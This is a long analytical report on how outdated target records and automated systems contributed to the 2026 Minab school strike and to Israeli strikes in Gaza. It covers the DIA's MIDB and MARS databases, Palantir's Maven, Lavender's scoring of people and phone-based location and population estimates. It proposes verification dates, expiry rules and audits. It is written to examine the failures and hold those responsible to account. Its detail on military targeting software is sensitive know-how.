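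The 2019 note, which became public in June, supports part of this account and undermines another part. People did fail to update the database. But at least one analyst had recognised the changes, which included a fairly conspicuous playground with blue and pink walls, so the failure was mostly in what happened afterwards.

Albergotti also argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in more information than human analysts and even an internet search could have exposed the error. A search would probably have found the school, but his sources described a procedure in which reviewers look over the targets one or two days before a strike and send any that look odd for a closer comparison of images by computer vision. Under that procedure, the software examines only the targets that a person already doubts. The school's record looked normal to anyone who had not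 seen recent images, so the target might never have reached the software. Nobody has established whether a reviewer asked for such a comparison at Minab.

The capability would be more useful if the military ran it on every fixed target before a war, without waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious. It would probably have worked for the Minab school, because the site had changed so much. But one case can't show how many false alarms the same check would raise across thousands of sites where somebody has only built a shed or repainted a roof.

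In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) focuses on the institution more than on individual analysts. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified civilians in 2021, and argues that the Pentagon's way of selecting targets is deeply flawed whether or not AI is involved. Later reporting mostly supports her. Each known failure before the strike involved a decision about procedure, such as keeping notes in a separate tool, leaving fixed sites until last or allowing commanders to set alerts aside.

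Crootof thinks that insufficient or inappropriate data probably led to the strike, and that AI lets bad data produce bad results faster, on a larger scale and with more confidence. She also doubts that a human in the loop solves this, because of automation bias. But she objects to blaming AI to excuse the people who decided how to use it.

### Did people rely too much on AI?

Officials in the internal inquiry later told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. This seems to conflict with what officials told The New York Times in March, but the two accounts may address different questions. In March, officials were discussing whether software had made the error, while the later officials were describing how people had used it, and people can trust a program too much even when it works as designed.

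The evidence that overreliance on the software contributed to the strike is weaker than the evidence for the outdated record. Anyone can look at the satellite images, but the claim about overreliance depends on unnamed officials, and the only specific behaviour they described was expecting Maven to flag problems. To show that overreliance contributed, the inquiry would need to identify someone who skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. The inquiry may have done so in the unreleased report. There is no such person in the public accounts, and no information on how many staff expected Maven to flag problems or whether any of them handled the Minab target.

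Palantir's defence is strongest on the origin of the mistake, because the label came from the DIA and the government was responsible for keeping it current. The defence is weaker on what happened afterwards, because a company that is not responsible for its customer's data can still design a display that makes old data look current. Palantir's statement that there is no evidence against its software is hard to assess while the Pentagon keeps the evidence secret. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that check the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, so the company evidently thought such a check was feasible.

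Just Security suggests that Maven could have made matters worse without introducing any error of its own. If the platform took in the DIA's old codes without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the mistake by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. An old database entry seems less in need of checking when it appears in a ranked list of recommended targets, with coordinates and a suggested weapon, because it then looks like the product of analysis. This is plausible, and automation bias usually works this way, but it remains a hypothesis until somebody shows what the officers saw on their screens.

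### Did speed turn an old mistake into a strike?

Woodcock and Dorsey, both researchers in international law, think the debate has focused too much on whether an AI system misidentified the school. They accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argue that it carried that intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed and scale and left people fewer opportunities to verify it. In an older, slower process, each delay gave people time to have doubts. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that these delays serve a purpose, and that without them reviewers merely ratify what the system proposes.

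Separate groups of officials cited by Bloomberg and CNN support the claim that haste mattered. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early days, told the Post that pressure to find more targets makes checks more necessary.

But speed does not fully explain the strike. The database stayed uncorrected for the seven years between the analyst's note and the strike, and that failure did not require AI or a shortage of time. In Belgrade, planners spent about three weeks on a single target and still bombed the wrong building. Central Command would probably have hit the school even after another month of work on the list if it had not compared the old entry with a new image.

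The administration, not the software, set the pace by asking for an overwhelming first day, and commanders decided to go ahead with records that analysts had not refreshed. Without Maven, staff would have needed hours for each target list and would have had trouble putting together so many targets in time. The technology therefore probably increased the risk, by letting commanders use old records faster than analysts could check them. Commanders could have used the time saved to reduce the risk, by having the staff who no longer had to prepare lists check fixed sites.

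The best-supported explanation is therefore that the military failed to correct a record it had reason to doubt, and then used it in a campaign that left too little time to check it. Overreliance on Maven may well have contributed. The public evidence does not show that Maven or Claude misidentified the building.

### The unreleased investigation

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The military opened a formal investigation in March, after the preliminary finding, and planned to interview everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a July CNN report, says that a general from outside Central Command led the investigation and that the command received the findings in April. An official told CNN that the delay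 since then was caused by the need to examine layers of mistakes going back years.

Analysts normally carry out a separate intelligence review after a notable strike, using satellite imagery and all other available information. By early July the military had not ordered one for Minab. One of CNN's sources said this was because the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation, but others considered the omission unprecedented. The others also said that Central Command had given only a few officers access to the interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used the information. Any other outdated records from the same database would have been just as dangerous in those strikes.

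Admiral Cooper of Central Command promised Congress in May that he would be transparent. The report on the strike was still unreleased in mid-October, and *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. They had not made a final decision on the date. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing, although other officials had described it as nearly complete for several months.

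Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to release the report. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, so the deadline would not start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

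## The US military intelligence database: keeping records of places current

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the official US target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), dates MIDB to the 1980s, while SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space* dates it to the 1990s. The military knew years before the strike on the Minab school that MIDB could not keep up. DIA began work on a successor in 2018, but American targeting still depended on MIDB in 2026.

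### What a record contains and who can change it

MIDB holds what the military calls foundational intelligence, which is information from all kinds of sources about other countries' forces and infrastructure. A record might consist of a satellite photo and an Excel spreadsheet, according to ClearanceJobs' *DIA Ramps Up New Database on Foreign Military Capabilities* (2023). Kathy Bukolt, who leads the replacement programme, told SIGNAL Media that the database is very text-heavy. Users therefore rely on descriptions of a place written some time ago, and the accompanying photo may be just as old.

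The fullest public description comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) sorts the organisations involved with MIDB by role. Producers, such as DIA, the intelligence centres of the armed services and the regional commands, write the official records. Contributors, such as NGA, supply images and other source material. Consumers use the records, often through other software connected to MIDB.

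Existing policies let only certain producers change records, each in its own field. This protects the database from careless edits, but the person who notices a change at a site may not be allowed to correct the record. For example, an imagery analyst at a contributing agency who sees a new playground has to tell a producer, who then has to find time to update the record.

GAO found that MIDB relied heavily on such manual work and could not use machine learning. It also lacked room for all the information that forces needed, and it contained no publicly available information, such as a school's website. DIA planned only limited software improvements while it built the replacement, so each delay to the new system left the military relying for longer on a database that DIA was not modernising.

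### Why errors stay in the database

At least two of the tools analysts use to comment on images have historically not been connected to the official database, according to people who know the platforms and spoke to Bloomberg for the Los Angeles Times. They said the problem continues. The 2019 note about Minab was in a tool of this kind.

Because staff update records by hand, managers also have to choose which countries to keep current. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that in the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria, which had been a low priority, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies had to update several thousand outdated targets there. They collected new satellite images and other intelligence, and the critical updates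 took more than a year.

That pace is too slow when a war is weeks away. If staff could refresh 4,000 records a year, they would need three months to refresh a list of 1,000 first-day targets. Tenet had asked in 1999 for databases that staff kept accurate all the time, but the Syrian and North Korean efforts were still the kind of rush he wanted to avoid.

One mistake can also spread through many records. Bukolt described a case in which analysts noticed conflicting information about two facilities. They traced the conflict to a faulty source that people had carried into hundreds of records. She could not say how the error got into MIDB or how long it had been there.

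### How many records go out of date: an illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how quickly a neglected database goes out of date. Suppose that sites change use at a constant rate λ (lambda) per year. The share of records that are still correct then falls by the same proportion each year, and after *t* years it is e^(−λt). The probability that a record of age *t* is outdated is therefore 1 − e^(−λt).

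If 1 percent of sites change use each year, the formula gives 1 − e^(−0.07), or 6.8 percent, for records that are seven years old, so about 68 of 1,000 such records would be outdated. A check that finds 90 percent of them would catch 61 and leave about 7. A second check with the same success rate would leave fewer than one on average if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but it could miss the same 7 if both checks used the same outdated photographs.

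The 1 percent is an assumption, and real rates must differ greatly by type of site. An office or a warehouse can get a new tenant in a week, while a dam or a runway is expensive to build and hard to use for anything else. The table uses invented rates to show how much these differences matter.

| Type of site (illustrative) | Assumed share changing use per year | Outdated among 1,000 seven-year-old records | Age at which 1 percent are outdated |
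|---|---|---|---|
| Dam or runway | 0.1% | 7 | 10 years |
| Barracks | 1% | 68 | 1 year |
| Rented city office | 5% | 295 | about 10 weeks |

Rates of change would also depend on the country and the period. A shrinking army gives up buildings, and a growing city increases demand for walled land near its centre. The model assumes that sites change independently and at a steady rate. This is least true in war, when a single offensive can lead displaced families to move into every empty barracks in a district.

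DIA could measure how often each type of record is out of date by drawing a random sample of that type, examining those places thoroughly and counting how many no longer match their records. The rate cannot be calculated from known disasters, because the Minab record came to public attention for being wrong, and nobody outside the government knows how many records of the same age were right.

### The replacement: MARS

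The new system is the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). DIA describes it on its website as a cloud-based system that automates routine work and prepares data for AI (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2023). GAO lists five planned modules, each for one subject, with functions for searching, displaying information and detecting anomalies. DIA released a basic version of the first module, which covers infrastructure, in May 2020.

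Scott Berrier, then DIA's director, said in 2023 that MARS "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds other sources, including open and purchased data shown on a map. Executive Gov reported that he also promised "alarms and tippers", automatic notices that something deserves an analyst's attention. This design could address several causes of the Minab error. But because MARS takes in everything from MIDB, it also takes in the outdated records, and somebody still has to find them.

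Bukolt's example of the faulty source is the best public evidence that MARS helps with this. Analysts could see the conflict because MARS showed the information side by side, and they corrected the hundreds of records 21 hours faster than they could have in MIDB. But this is a single success chosen by the head of the programme, and it began with two entries that disagreed. Analysts would have no conflict to notice if the database held only one entry for a building and that entry was old.

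In 2020, GAO identified risks to the database's accuracy. DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records, which would remove the bottleneck at the producers, but it was unclear how the agency would check all the entries in time. DIA also wanted a high degree of automation, but the technology for validating the algorithms in a way analysts could understand was immature, and its trials had produced mixed results.

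Connecting MARS to other systems was also difficult. Hundreds of intelligence and planning tools draw on MIDB, and many would need changes before they could make full use of MARS. An early estimate put the cost of adapting just three targeting systems at $155 million. Secrecy rules restrict how data move between organisations and networks, and some units in the field lack the bandwidth for a web-based system. GAO also warned that people might not switch if MARS differed too much from what they knew.

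GAO's only formal recommendation was that DIA write a comprehensive plan for consulting the system's users. It had found a gap in consultation with Central Command, the headquarters that later planned the Iran strikes. MARS officials counted a test group there among their main sources of feedback on the infrastructure module, but officials from the command said they had given no input on its features. DIA issued the plan in June 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation. Consulting users helps developers build what those users need, but it does not validate algorithms or connect databases.

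MARS then fell behind schedule. In November 2023 Berrier expected it to start operating in spring 2024 and to be complete in 2025. By October 2024 the agency expected to complete it in 2026, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late*. According to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, completion was expected in early 2026, and MIDB would close afterwards. Bukolt said that analysts were already using MARS and that the remaining problems looked routine.

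In April 2026, two months after Minab, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it for the Los Angeles Times. MIDB and MARS were both in use, but the full move to MARS was years behind schedule, and official targeting data still relied on MIDB. The doctrine called MIDB the national database for all target and no-strike lists. It also acknowledged that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for targeting and told staff not to rely on local databases.

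Bukolt's optimism and the doctrine's description may both be accurate, because analysts can do much of their research in MARS while the targeting tools still take their data from MIDB. In that case, an analyst could see current information about a site while a targeting officer sees old information, unless every correction goes back into MIDB.

### Verification dates and expiry

The simplest remedy is to show when somebody last verified a record and to keep that date on every copy. Maven, a printed folder and a pilot's tablet would then all show "use last verified 2014" beside the word "barracks".

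Minab shows why a single date isn't enough. Several people reviewed the building after 2019 without updating the database. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target. If each review had reset the date, the record would have looked more current each time without becoming any more accurate. A useful entry would record what the reviewer checked and with what evidence. For example, it could show that the coordinates were confirmed in 2023 using a 2019 image, and that the building's use was last confirmed in 2014. The reader could then see that nobody had checked the building's use for years.

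An expiry date goes further by making the record unusable until somebody reviews it. The last column of the table offers a way to set one. If commanders accept that 1 percent of records may be outdated, the maximum age is about 0.01 divided by λ. That gives ten years for the invented dam rate and ten weeks for the invented office rate. A single limit for every type of place would waste analysts' time on dams or leave offices unchecked for too long.

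A strict expiry rule can remove valid targets just when a commander wants them, and the pressure to override it is strongest at the start of a war. An alert that an officer can dismiss, like those CNN's sources described before the Iran strikes, doesn't prevent anyone from using an expired target. The software could instead block the target until a named officer gives a written reason for using it. Commanders could still accept the risk, but only one target at a time, and investigators could later see who had decided what.

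Spreading reviews over peacetime would reduce the pressure on analysts. If the records for 1,000 barracks each had to be reviewed at least once a year, analysts would review about 20 a week instead of facing all 1,000 at once in a crisis.

### Making an analyst's doubt visible to everyone

When an analyst records a doubt about a site, everyone who uses the site's record needs to see it, whichever program the analyst used. One way to do this is to give each building a permanent identifying number and attach every remark to that number, so that software opening the building's record also retrieves the remarks. With this system, a targeting officer who opened the Minab entry in 2026 would have seen the 2019 note beside the old classification.

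This could also ease GAO's concern about letting everyone edit, because any analyst could mark a record as doubtful but only an authorised producer could settle the question and rewrite the entry. Marking a record would hold up its use as a target. Too many careless doubts would overwhelm the producers, so DIA would have to track how many remained open and for how long.

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of information came from. If every entry lists its sources, an analyst who discovers that one is unreliable can find all the entries that depend on it. Reviewers can also see when several entries cite the same report and may therefore share its errors. After Belgrade, Hamre proposed a form of provenance, a record of how the analyst had found each location.

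Secrecy makes both measures harder, because an analyst's note may rest on a source that most MIDB users have no permission to see. A partial answer is to pass on the warning without the reason. The user then sees only that somebody with more information doubts the building's recorded use, which is enough to make the user ask about it.

### Automated change detection

Software can check far more sites for physical changes than people can. It first aligns an old and a new image so that each point on the ground is at the same place in both. It then compares their brightness, or features such as edges and textures that a neural network calculates from small patches. It marks a change wherever the difference exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold finds more real changes but also produces more false alarms.

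Two satellite pictures of a building can differ in many ways even when its use hasn't changed. Shadows move with the sun, fields change colour, and a tall building seems to lean when the satellite photographs it from another angle. Programs can learn to ignore much of this, though they too can make more errors when new pictures differ from the ones they were trained on, a problem called distribution shift.

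The usual accuracy figures for change detection can mislead. If 99 percent of the ground in a pair of images has stayed the same, a program that never reports a change is right about 99 percent of the pixels. More useful measures are recall, the share of real changes that the program finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. For target records, both should count sites rather than pixels, because a program can outline a new roof perfectly and miss the one gate that separates a school from a base.

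Even a fairly good program can produce mostly false alarms when real changes are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, 68 are outdated and 932 are still right. If the software flags 90 percent of the outdated sites and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the others, analysts receive 61 true alarms and 93 false ones, so only about 40 percent are real. Reviewing 154 sites is still much less work than reviewing 1,000, but analysts who find nothing behind most alarms may start to dismiss them too quickly.

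The more serious limit is that some changes of use don't alter the building, as when a clinic takes over a ministry's offices. If a third of the 68 changes were like this, software that caught 90 percent of the visible ones would find about 41 and miss 27, compared with 7 missed if all 68 were visible. Better images of the buildings would not reduce the 27 much.

Patterns of activity might show what a building is used for. According to GAO, users in DIA's early workshops for MARS asked for a way to see how a facility operates at different times, so they could learn what is normal there. A building where crowds arrive every morning and leave at midday, except in the summer holidays, is probably a school rather than an arms depot. Seeing that pattern requires many images taken at the right hours, or other data such as traffic, and an ordinary record may have neither.

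Albergotti gives no recall or precision figures for the image-comparison software that the US military uses on targets a reviewer has questioned. The software's performance on those targets would be a poor guide to its performance on a whole database, where a far smaller share of sites has changed.

### Checking records against public maps and listings

Public information can reveal changes that images miss, because the people who run a school or clinic usually want others to find it. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated check of MIDB against sites such as Google Maps could flag conflicts for a person to review. In late June 2026 the Pentagon introduced a similar project using AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

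For Minab, a program would take the building's coordinates, search maps, business directories and websites for anything within, say, 100 metres, and compare the results with the military classification. A conflict between "school" and "naval facility" is easy to detect. The check also requires few enough resources to run on every record each month.

The main advantage of checking public maps over reviewing the file again is independence, because the people who list a school online cannot have copied the database's mistake. But public maps have their own errors and gaps, particularly in poor or closed countries, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of whether civilians use a building and should not count as verification. An opponent could also invent a clinic to protect a command post. A conflict between a public listing and the database should therefore put the target on hold until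 a person has looked into it, but should not take it off the list permanently.

### The checks added to Maven after Minab

The functions that Palantir added to Maven after the strike do something similar. They flag inconsistencies and check for anything that would disqualify a target, according to the person who described them to Bloomberg for its later investigation in the Los Angeles Times. The person said the work had already caught some anomalies.

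This is encouraging but is little evidence of how well the functions work. The Los Angeles Times gives no error rates for them, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published any, so outsiders don't know how many anomalies the software found, how many were real mistakes, or how many outdated records it missed. It is also unclear which sources the software searches. If it reads only the target's file, it could not have found the Minab error unless that file contained the 2019 note or a recent image.

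The functions could create a new risk. Staff who already expected Maven to flag old information now have more reason to trust a target without a warning, although they cannot know how much the check misses.

The military could measure this without waiting for another strike. Testers could take several hundred sites whose current use they have independently established, give some of them their old classifications, and run all the records through Maven. The share of planted errors it flags would be its recall, and the number of correct records it flags would show how much unnecessary work it creates for analysts. The test would need to include buildings that changed use without changing shape, since using only cases as visible as Minab would overstate the software's accuracy.

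## Israeli targeting systems in Gaza: locations and population estimates when people move

A person's recorded location can be wrong within minutes, unlike that of a barracks, which can stay correct for decades. In the Gaza war, which began after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly used software to identify suspected militants, learn when they were at home and estimate how many civilians were nearby. All three tasks relied heavily on mobile phone data, and the war has displaced almost everyone in Gaza.

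Most public knowledge of this software comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six of them described how the software scored and tracked people. Human Rights Watch (2024) added evidence from the military's publications, including data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what the officers said. They did not answer the detailed questions that Human Rights Watch sent in May 2024, and Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the IDF used each tool.

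### How quickly a location expires

If the military last located a man three hours ago and he walks at 5 km/h, he may now be anywhere within 15 km of that location. A circle of that radius covers about 707 square kilometres, nearly twice the area of the Gaza Strip. More generally, the radius is the error in the original location plus speed multiplied by time. If the original error is small, doubling the time roughly quadruples the area.

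Few people walk in a straight line for three hours, so the circle is an outer limit. For a strike on a house, what matters most is whether the man is still inside, and he can leave in less than a minute. The earlier formula for outdated records also works here, with hours in place of years. If people leave home at a constant rate of 10 percent an hour, the chance that he has gone after three hours is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 percent. At 1 percent an hour, which might suit the middle of a quiet night, the chance is about 3 percent. Both rates are invented, and the real rate would rise sharply after an evacuation order or a nearby explosion.

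### How Lavender scores people

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It used surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million residents. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names. A related system, the Gospel, suggests buildings to target rather than people, and much less is known about how it works.

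Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers train an algorithm on data about people already identified as militants and many others whose status is unknown. The algorithm finds characteristics common in the first group and gives high scores to other people who share them. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Its examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Nobody outside the military can confirm which of these Lavender uses.

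About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the voice on the phone was male, a check that could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man.

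If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A random sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate a rate to within a few percentage points. The bigger problem is that the threshold kept changing. B. said that officers lowered it when targets ran short, and the list then filled with police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose 20,000 people scored above the original threshold and 90 percent of them were militants. If a lower threshold added 17,000 people, of whom only 60 percent were militants, the share of militants on the whole list would fall to 76 percent, and the original check would not reveal the drop.

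The result also depended on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data used a loose definition of "Hamas operative" that included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same definition, they would have marked some of Lavender's mistakes as correct. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that no independent body has audited the figure.

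The IDF dispute the basic description of Lavender. In a statement quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, they called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". They told +972 Magazine that such tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that people specify the attributes of a Hamas member, and the software finds matching profiles and displays them to analysts. A database can contain a scoring function, so calling Lavender a database does little to resolve the dispute. The main disagreement is over whether analysts carried out the independent examination that the rules required.

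### What displacement does to the scores

If Lavender treats a change of address as suspicious, mass displacement would make that signal nearly useless. In peacetime, a man who moves three times in a year may be hiding, but after an evacuation order most of his neighbours have moved too. Displaced families also share phones, buy replacements and join new chat groups to find food and missing relatives. Scores could rise across the population without anybody joining an armed group, and a fixed threshold would then mark more civilians, an example of distribution shift. The accuracy check took place about two weeks into the war, so it could not have measured the effect of later displacement.

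Records of who uses which phone also go out of date. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. The software might locate the phone correctly and still lead the air force to the wrong man. One source said that people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war, and that no automatic method could reliably determine who had which number.

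These errors compound. Suppose the affiliation score is right in 90 percent of cases, the phone is still with its recorded owner in 90 percent, and he is still in the house in 90 percent. If the three are independent, all of them hold in only about 73 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The phone and house figures are invented, but even an accurate affiliation score does not measure where a person is.

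Some of the officers defended the system. One said the military had to accept a margin of error because there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. These arguments compare Lavender with hurried or angry people, but neither justifies skipping an easy check, such as whether a phone had a new owner.

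More recent accounts add witnesses but rely partly on the same journalist. *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender article, presents 24 military insiders, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*. The film-makers disguised the insiders' faces and voices, which protects them but makes their accounts hard to check. The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* quotes the IDF chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, calling the film a "deliberate distortion of reality".

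Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a legal analysis of Lavender in June 2026. In the interview *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, they say they relied on press investigations, including Abraham's, and found the systems described there technically plausible. Woodcock also cites the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems' figure of 850,000 targets detected in real time in Gaza and Lebanon by the end of 2025. She infers that the military may have targeted half the population and infrastructure or more. That does not follow from the figure alone, because one person or vehicle can be detected many times while moving.

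### Alerts when a person reaches home

To bomb a marked person, the air force needs a location as well as a name and a score. The officers said that surveillance systems linked each marked person to a family house. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", then followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, which relies on mobile phone locations, but could not confirm other technical details. There is no published error rate for the alerts, and the 20-second check concerned the target's sex, not whether he was still at home.

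B. described air force attacks at 5 a.m. on all the houses that officers had marked. An alert from 10 p.m. the previous evening would be seven hours old by then. Someone who fears an attack, or whose neighbourhood is under bombardment, may leave at any hour, though most people stay home overnight. Another source said he had often taken part in attacks on houses where "the person wasn't even home" (quoted in a Philadelphia Inquirer column, 2024). According to +972 Magazine, this happened because officers did not check in real time whether the target was home.

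Power and network failures can make an old location look current. Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, the only power station ran out of fuel, and bombing damaged the telephone network. If a phone's battery dies inside a house, its last recorded position is that house. Unless the software marks the position as expired, the owner will appear to be there long after he has left. Human Rights Watch argues that even with a working network, neither cell tower data nor a phone's GPS data is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack.

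Displacement also makes recorded addresses unreliable. A man may sleep in a tent, a school or a cousin's flat while three other families shelter in his old home. The officers told +972 Magazine that the destruction of homes and the displacement of nearly everyone had made it harder to rely on intelligence databases and automated house-locating programs. They gave this, along with American pressure, as a reason the mass targeting of junior militants had stopped by April 2024.

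The IDF rejected "outright" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of reported AI failures. It also told +972 Magazine that it assesses the expected harm to civilians for each target individually. Neither reply establishes how old a target's location data could be when a bomb fell.

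### Estimating how many civilians remain

On 13 October 2023, the military ordered more than one million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours. It followed their movement on a map that divided the territory into 620 blocks and coloured each one by how much of its population had left. The system tracked more than one million phones, mainly by estimating their positions from nearby cell towers. Officers told journalists that the results influenced which actions the military could take and which weapons it could use in each place.

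The estimates also need a starting population. Human Rights Watch found population figures for each of the 620 blocks in the source code of the military's evacuation website, and they were consistent with census data about ten years old. The files also listed population movements, attacks and the positions of Israeli forces as of mid-November 2023. This is stronger evidence than an anonymous account because anyone could download it from the military's site, although Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used it. If the military used the data in operations, planners were applying recent movement estimates to an outdated count of residents.

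Phone counts are an unreliable measure of how many people remain in an area. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, or about 45 for every 100 residents. At that rate, a block of 10,000 people would have roughly 4,500 phones. If only 900 are still transmitting, a direct comparison suggests that 20 percent of the residents, or 2,000 people, remain. But if only 40 percent of the phones still in the block have power and a signal, the 900 represent 2,250 phones and about 5,000 people.

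A dead phone could therefore cause opposite errors in the two kinds of system. The tracking program might keep showing a militant at home after he had left, because that was his phone's last position, while the population estimate might count neighbours with dead phones as gone when they were still there.

People without phones are another gap in the estimate. Muhammad Shehada, a political analyst from Gaza, told +972 Magazine that those who stay behind include elderly and disabled people, pregnant women and orphans with nobody to help them leave. If these people are less likely than others to have a working phone, the estimate will be least accurate for them.

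Besides phone data, the estimates drew on software that analysed drone footage to count civilians in an area, according to two people cited in a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. The footage could correct some errors in the phone data, but drones cannot see people indoors. A New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews criticised the overall method, which Nukta reports as a "crude statistical model". The Times also found that the military struck targets with less intelligence than in earlier wars, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods had consistently followed the law, Country News reports.

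### Why an average can be wrong for every house

In +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them* (June 2025), two intelligence sources described how the military turned these estimates into figures for single buildings. Officers treated an area as "green" if the software estimated that no more than 20 percent of its people remained. The software then reduced the number of residents in every house by the area's evacuation rate. If 80 percent had left the area, it listed a house with ten residents before the war as having two, often without any detailed examination.

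If 80 percent of people leave an area of 100 houses with ten residents each, 200 remain, an average of two per house. But people usually leave as families, and those who stay often move in together. The table shows three ways the 200 could be living.

| Where the 200 people are | Estimate for each house | People in each occupied house | Empty houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stay in every house | 2 | 2 | 0 |
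| Twenty families of ten stay | 2 | 10 | 80 |
| Those families pair up in ten houses | 2 | 20 | 90 |

The area total is right in all three cases. In the last two, the estimate is wrong for every house, too high for the empty ones and too low for the occupied ones. These errors would cancel out over many randomly chosen houses, but the military does not choose houses at random. If it attacks a house because a target's phone has just appeared there, the house is probably occupied. The estimate should then be the average number of people in occupied houses, which is 10 or 20 in the last two cases, not 2.

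The same sources said that an area of Khan Younis appeared green on the military's tables when many people were plainly still there. In May 2025, a strike on a house in that city killed nine of Dr Alaa al-Najjar's ten children and fatally wounded her husband. The military said that it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. It is not known what occupancy figure, if any, the military had for the house. +972 Magazine reported that a separate strike on a school killed three times as many civilians as the military had estimated were there.

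The IDF had not replied to the June 2025 article when it was published. The article's claim about individual houses relies on only two anonymous sources, but the method they describe fits the block-by-block data that Human Rights Watch had found independently a year earlier. The article also alleges that the military knew the estimates were false and used them to justify strikes. The leaked data can't confirm or refute this because it shows the figures, not what the officers believed.

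### Expiry times, fresh confirmation and counts for each building

An expiry time on every location would stop officers from acting on old alerts. The software would record when the phone last transmitted and withdraw the alert after a set period. The rule for database records also applies here. If the accepted chance that the person has left is 1 percent, the alert should expire after about six minutes when the chance of leaving is 10 percent an hour, and after one hour when it is 1 percent an hour. When a phone stops transmitting, the display should change from "at home" to "location unknown". The record of who owns the phone needs its own expiry time, because someone else may have the phone even when its position is current.

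The map could also replace each dot with a circle that grows until a new observation arrives. This makes an old location look uncertain, but officers can respond to that uncertainty by destroying more buildings unless the military also has a rule against striking large circles. According to +972 Magazine, the military authorised the killing of about 300 civilians in October 2023 to attack a Hamas commander, Ayman Nofal, whom it had located only imprecisely. A resident said that the attack destroyed 16 to 18 houses. B. recalled strikes on four buildings when officers knew that the target was in one of them.

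Renewed confirmation means checking, just before a strike, that the right person is still there. Israel did this in earlier wars. The officers said that staff then had to establish in real time when a target was at home, which was manageable for a few dozen senior commanders. The confirmation should not come from the same phone, because if someone else has borrowed it, a second signal repeats the first mistake. A recognised voice or a recent sighting would be more independent evidence. Even then, a person can walk 83 metres in each minute between the last check and the impact.

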